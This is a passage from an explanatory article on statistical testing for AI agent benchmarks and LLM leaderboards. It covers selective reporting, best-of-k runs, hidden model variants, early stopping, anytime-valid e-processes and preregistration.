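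Al-Haque and Johnson also report that wording matters more for tasks of average predicted difficulty. In 70% of those tasks, at least one wording feature is among the five that contribute most to the prediction, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. This finding is weaker than it seems. A prediction is close to average mainly when the patch and repository features contribute little or cancel out, and when they contribute little, other features can more easily rank in the top five. Half of the 54 features concern wording, so a random ordering would put at least one of them in the top five 97% of the time.

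Al-Haque and Johnson also split the data by task, with about 29 tasks per repository. Tasks from the same repository have similar repository features, so the model's predictions for held-out tasks may partly reflect how the agent did on other tasks from that repository. Holding out whole repositories would show how much of the 83.9% carries over to new projects. The study also covers only one agent, so it can't show which difficulties other agents share.

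Held-out tasks can also confirm a single correlation. A researcher might search 250 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for promising features, then test only those features on the other 250. Of 20 irrelevant features, one would pass the search on average and then have a 5% chance of passing the second test. Splitting the tasks reduces power, however. A true correlation of 0.15 would pass both stages about 44% of the time, while a Bonferroni correction for 20 features on all 500 tasks would detect it about 63% of the time. Correction is therefore better for a short, fixed list of features. Held-out tasks are worth the lost power when the researcher has tried so many features, scales and cut-offs that nobody can count the tests.

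## How do selective reporting and early stopping invalidate a p-value?

Corrections for testing many agents or many features work only if the analyst counts every test, but some tests never appear in the published results. A p-value also includes the probability of results that could have occurred but didn't, which assumes the analyst would have analyzed those results the same way. If different data would have led to a different analysis, the stated p-value is usually too low.

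### One test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this problem arises even when researchers run only one test. In their view, researchers often look at the data and choose one sensible analysis, but would have chosen another, equally sensible one if the data had looked different. Few try dozens of analyses and report the best. In one of their examples, a study of political attitudes found a significant effect in its US sample only after the researchers removed two unreliable survey questions, a decision that may have been right but depended on the data.

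Agent evaluators make similar decisions about which tasks to exclude. Suppose A had won 29 of the 45 discordant tasks and B 16, for an exact p-value of 0.072. Before running any test, A's developers look through the 16 tasks that only B passed and find one where a slow server pushed A over the time limit. They drop it, which leaves a 29–15 split with a p-value of 0.049. The exclusion is defensible and the developers ran only one test, but they would have had little reason to look if A had led 30–15, which is already significant. If the leading agent's developers always found such a task when they needed one, the test's Type I error rate with 45 discordant tasks would double from 3.6% to 7.2%.

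Time limits and prompts allow the same flexibility. A tester who rewrites A's prompt after a disappointing run, but leaves B's alone, has given A two chances and B one. Extending the time limit after seeing which agent ran out of time also favours that agent. It is safest to make these choices before the run. If a task turns out to be faulty later, someone who can't see the pass/fail results can decide whether to drop it for both agents.

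Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with other data, because anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning. They add that what researchers would have done matters little when real differences are large and measurements are precise. These conditions seldom hold for agents ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends a multiverse analysis, which repeats the comparison under every reasonable combination of choices. For two agents, this could mean reporting the pass-rate gap with and without the disputed tasks at each of two time limits. A lead that appears in only some versions is not robust. The check is useful even when the analysis plan was fixed in advance, because that plan covers only one combination.

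### The best of five runs

Suppose a developer runs an agent five times on SWE-bench Verified and publishes the highest score. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on this benchmark. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is on average about 1.7 points too high. That is nearly nine of the 500 tasks, far more than the usual gap between adjacent entries at the top of the leaderboard. Publishing the best of two runs adds 0.8 points on average, and the best of ten adds 2.3.

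If one agent reports the best of five runs and an equally good rival reports a single run, the first agent scores higher five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. A test that treats both scores as ordinary single runs, and whose result applies only to these 500 tasks, would find the first agent significantly better about 9% of the time instead of 2.5%. Reporting the average of the five runs avoids this bias and requires no extra runs.

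### Hidden variants behind a leaderboard score

Developers can also select among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper proposes that every submitted score should stay public. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

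Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so they can't apply a standard correction for multiple comparisons. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many private versions the developer could have tried with the published lead remaining statistically significant. The null hypothesis is that none of the developer's versions is truly better than the competitor.

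The Bonferroni correction is a quick way to account for reporting only the best of k versions of an agent. The best version's lead is still significant if k times its one-sided p-value is at most 0.05. A's lead over B has a one-sided p-value of 0.018, so it is still significant if A was the best of two versions (0.036) but not if A was the best of three (0.054).

Bonferroni is too strict for versions that resemble each other, because near-copies give the developer little to choose from. Yang and Chen scale each score to a variance of 1 and assume a correlation ρ_w between any two versions and ρ_b between a version and the competitor. If all are equally good, the probability that the best of k versions leads by more than m is

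P(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))ᵏ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and G, the part of the lead that all versions share, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. Once G is fixed, the versions vary independently, so the kth power is the probability that all of them stay below m. The result is a curve that gives the largest safe k for each value of ρ_w. In the paper's scenarios, 27 correlated versions require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

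Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on 28,659 questions. Even before adjusting for selection, 391 of the leads were not significant. This reflects ordinary sampling noise and is not evidence of hidden testing.

The top model's lead had a z of 2.61, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 versions. To remain significant with 27 versions, the lead would require a correlation between versions of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Every public model family measured on the leaderboard's own score had at least one pair of models with a correlation of 0.79 or lower. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead had a z of 3.01 and remained significant with 27 versions, both at an assumed correlation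 of 0.56 and under Bonferroni.

The correlation is the weak point of the method. For one family of models it was 0.90 across all questions but 0.46 for the average of two tests, because the smaller test produced 91% of the variance of that average and the models agreed less on it. Resampling whole subjects instead of single questions raised the figure to 0.92. Outsiders cannot measure the correlation for a company's private versions. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of versions before scoring any of them. Its guarantee does not cover developers who use each score to design the next version, which is a natural way to improve an agent. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer chose them, or test the winner on new data.

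### Stopping when the lead looks significant

Agent runs are expensive, so testers may work in batches and test the pass-rate gap for significance after each one. Each new test gives another chance of a false positive, yet *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding data after a non-significant result as a legitimate way to increase power.

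Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect of repeated testing at equal intervals. In 33 of the 40 cancer trials he had surveyed, researchers analysed the results while the trial was still running, mostly without a rule for when to stop.

| Number of tests | Type I error with each test at 5% | Level per test for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
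| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Testing after every 60 of 300 planned tasks and stopping at the first significant result nearly triples the Type I error rate. The rate stays below the 23% that five independent tests would produce because each test reuses the earlier data. If testing continued indefinitely, a significant result would eventually appear even if the agents' true pass rates were equal.

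The last column contains Pocock's remedy, which requires testers to fix the number of tests in advance. In his example of a lymphoma trial, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. The difference has a p-value of 0.039, which is significant for a single test but not for the last of five. A's 30–15 split, with a chi-squared p-value of 0.025, would not be significant on a fifth test either. A would need 31–14. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as an exhausted budget, does not invalidate the p-value.

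### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Testers who want to check the results after every task can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null.

For two agents, the gambler can bet on each discordant task. If A has won b of them so far and B has won c, one suitable bet multiplies the money by

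2(b + 1)/(b + c + 2) if A wins the next one, and 2(c + 1)/(b + c + 2) if B wins.

If the agents are equally good, both outcomes have probability ½ and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers can stop and reject the null hypothesis whenever the total reaches $20, however often they have looked. After b wins for A and c for B, the total is

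2ᵇ⁺ᶜ × b! c!/(b + c + 1)!.

A's 30–15 split yields only $2.22. With 45 discordant tasks, A would need a 33–12 split to reach $20. If A kept winning two thirds of the discordant tasks, the total would first reach $20 at 60–30, after about 600 tasks instead of 300. A bet tailored to the expected gap would need fewer extra tasks, but it would still need some. The tasks also have to come in random order, since a benchmark that starts with the kind of task A does well on would favour A early.

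The corresponding interval is a confidence sequence, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look simultaneously, so testers can stop at any point and report the current interval. The one based on this bet contains every value that the gambler has not yet won enough money to reject. If A wins 30 discordant tasks and B wins 15, the interval for A's true share of discordant tasks is 44% to 85%, compared with 52% to 79% for the ordinary Wilson interval.

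### Leaderboards that keep growing

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to whole leaderboards in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. Every model attempts the full benchmark repeatedly, and each pair of models has two e-processes, one for each direction of the difference. A version of Holm's procedure for e-processes limits the chance of declaring any false winner to 5% across all pairs and all looks.

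In simulations with ten models and 100 tasks, paired t-tests with the ordinary Holm correction, repeated after each run, declared at least one false winner in 21% to 30% of cases. The new method declared none in 500 repetitions of each setting, but it needed more runs. When tasks were independent and equally hard for equally good models, it identified the four best models after 24 runs on average, compared with 10 for the t-tests. The smallest real gap was 4.5 points, so detecting gaps of that size took the new method about 2,400 attempts per model. When groups of five tasks were related, it took 47 runs, compared with 24 for the t-tests.

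Large benchmarks and wide gaps between models require far fewer runs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gao and colleagues could tell apart 41 of 45 pairs of models after two runs of 1,319 questions. On the tool-use benchmark ACEBench, they could not tell apart the top two models even after 20 runs.

When a leaderboard adds a model, it can keep the stored runs of the existing models and start new e-processes only for the newcomer's pairs. The operator divides the 5% error budget in advance, for example 2.5% for the initial models, 1.25% for the first newcomer and half the previous share for each later one. The evidence required therefore doubles with each newcomer, from at least $80 for the first to at least $160 for the second. Because a real advantage makes the money grow roughly exponentially, each doubling requires a similar amount of extra data. Gao and colleagues prove that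 this works but did not test it, since their experiments gave the whole budget to the initial models. The guarantee holds only if the decision to add a model does not depend on its results, so it does not cover a company that tests versions privately and submits the best one.

If the tasks change, the e-processes restart at 1, because evidence about the old benchmark does not apply to the new one. The method tests only whether the agents' pass rates differ on a fixed set of tasks. It also assumes that runs are independent, which nobody can verify from the scores alone. For example, a shared cache could make one run resemble another.

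### Preregistration and held-out tasks

Preregistration can fix exclusions, prompts and stopping rules in advance, as well as the direction of a one-sided test. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed it for language-processing research in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). They also favoured registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a study before the results exist.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises several objections to preregistration. Researchers can explore first and register afterwards, and making a public prediction may make them more determined to prove it right. The most serious objection is that if registration has to come before data collection, each dataset allows only one preregistered study, and few NLP papers introduce a new dataset. Søgaard et al. would require preregistration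 only where false positives could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal systems.

The objection about reused data applies strongly to SWE-bench Verified, because developers know its tasks well. But a new agent has no results on those tasks until someone runs it, so its developers can still commit to an analysis plan beforehand. Readers can't tell from the plan how many private runs preceded it.

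Researchers also depart from their plans. Gringras planned to exclude pilot data, but only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run received detailed scores, and 540 of the 785 scores in the analysis came from a pilot. The study also gave the models a general instruction that the plan had ruled out. The paper lists each departure next to the original plan.

Tasks that nobody has used during development offer stronger protection. A developer can choose among 27 versions on one set of tasks and run the winner once on another. The final test then needs no correction for the choice. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, used this approach. Before producing any output on a test set, the researchers recorded the system, the scoring program and the hypotheses, along with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. They then ran the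 test once. After finding a measurement flaw on earlier data, they amended the plan for their third test set before reading any of its answers.

What researchers already know can still influence a study that uses held-out data. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) kept its test data sealed until the plan was final, but its authors wrote the plan after two earlier studies and acknowledge that they knew which direction to expect. A held-out set also loses its value once developers have used its results to improve the agent.

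Software can enforce a plan more strictly. Madras and colleagues built DISCO, a system in which AI agents search for patterns in another model's behaviour. Before generating queries for a new hypothesis, an agent must fix the type of test, the measure, the baseline and the direction, and the system reuses that plan whenever it returns to the hypothesis. A separate agent writes the queries without seeing earlier answers. In the strict version, the agent that chooses hypotheses sees only a coarse rating of the evidence for each one.

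Simpler methods, which let agents announce patterns on their own judgement, showed why such rules are needed. Between 40% and 95% of their discoveries were false. One agent claimed that an image model's accuracy at completing half-hidden Chinese characters fell below 90%, but the model got 95 of 100 new examples right. Adding an e-value procedure to these methods brought the false share down to around its 10% target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. DISCO recovered part of that loss. However, it can generate new queries for every test, while an agent benchmark with 300 tasks soon runs out of unused ones.
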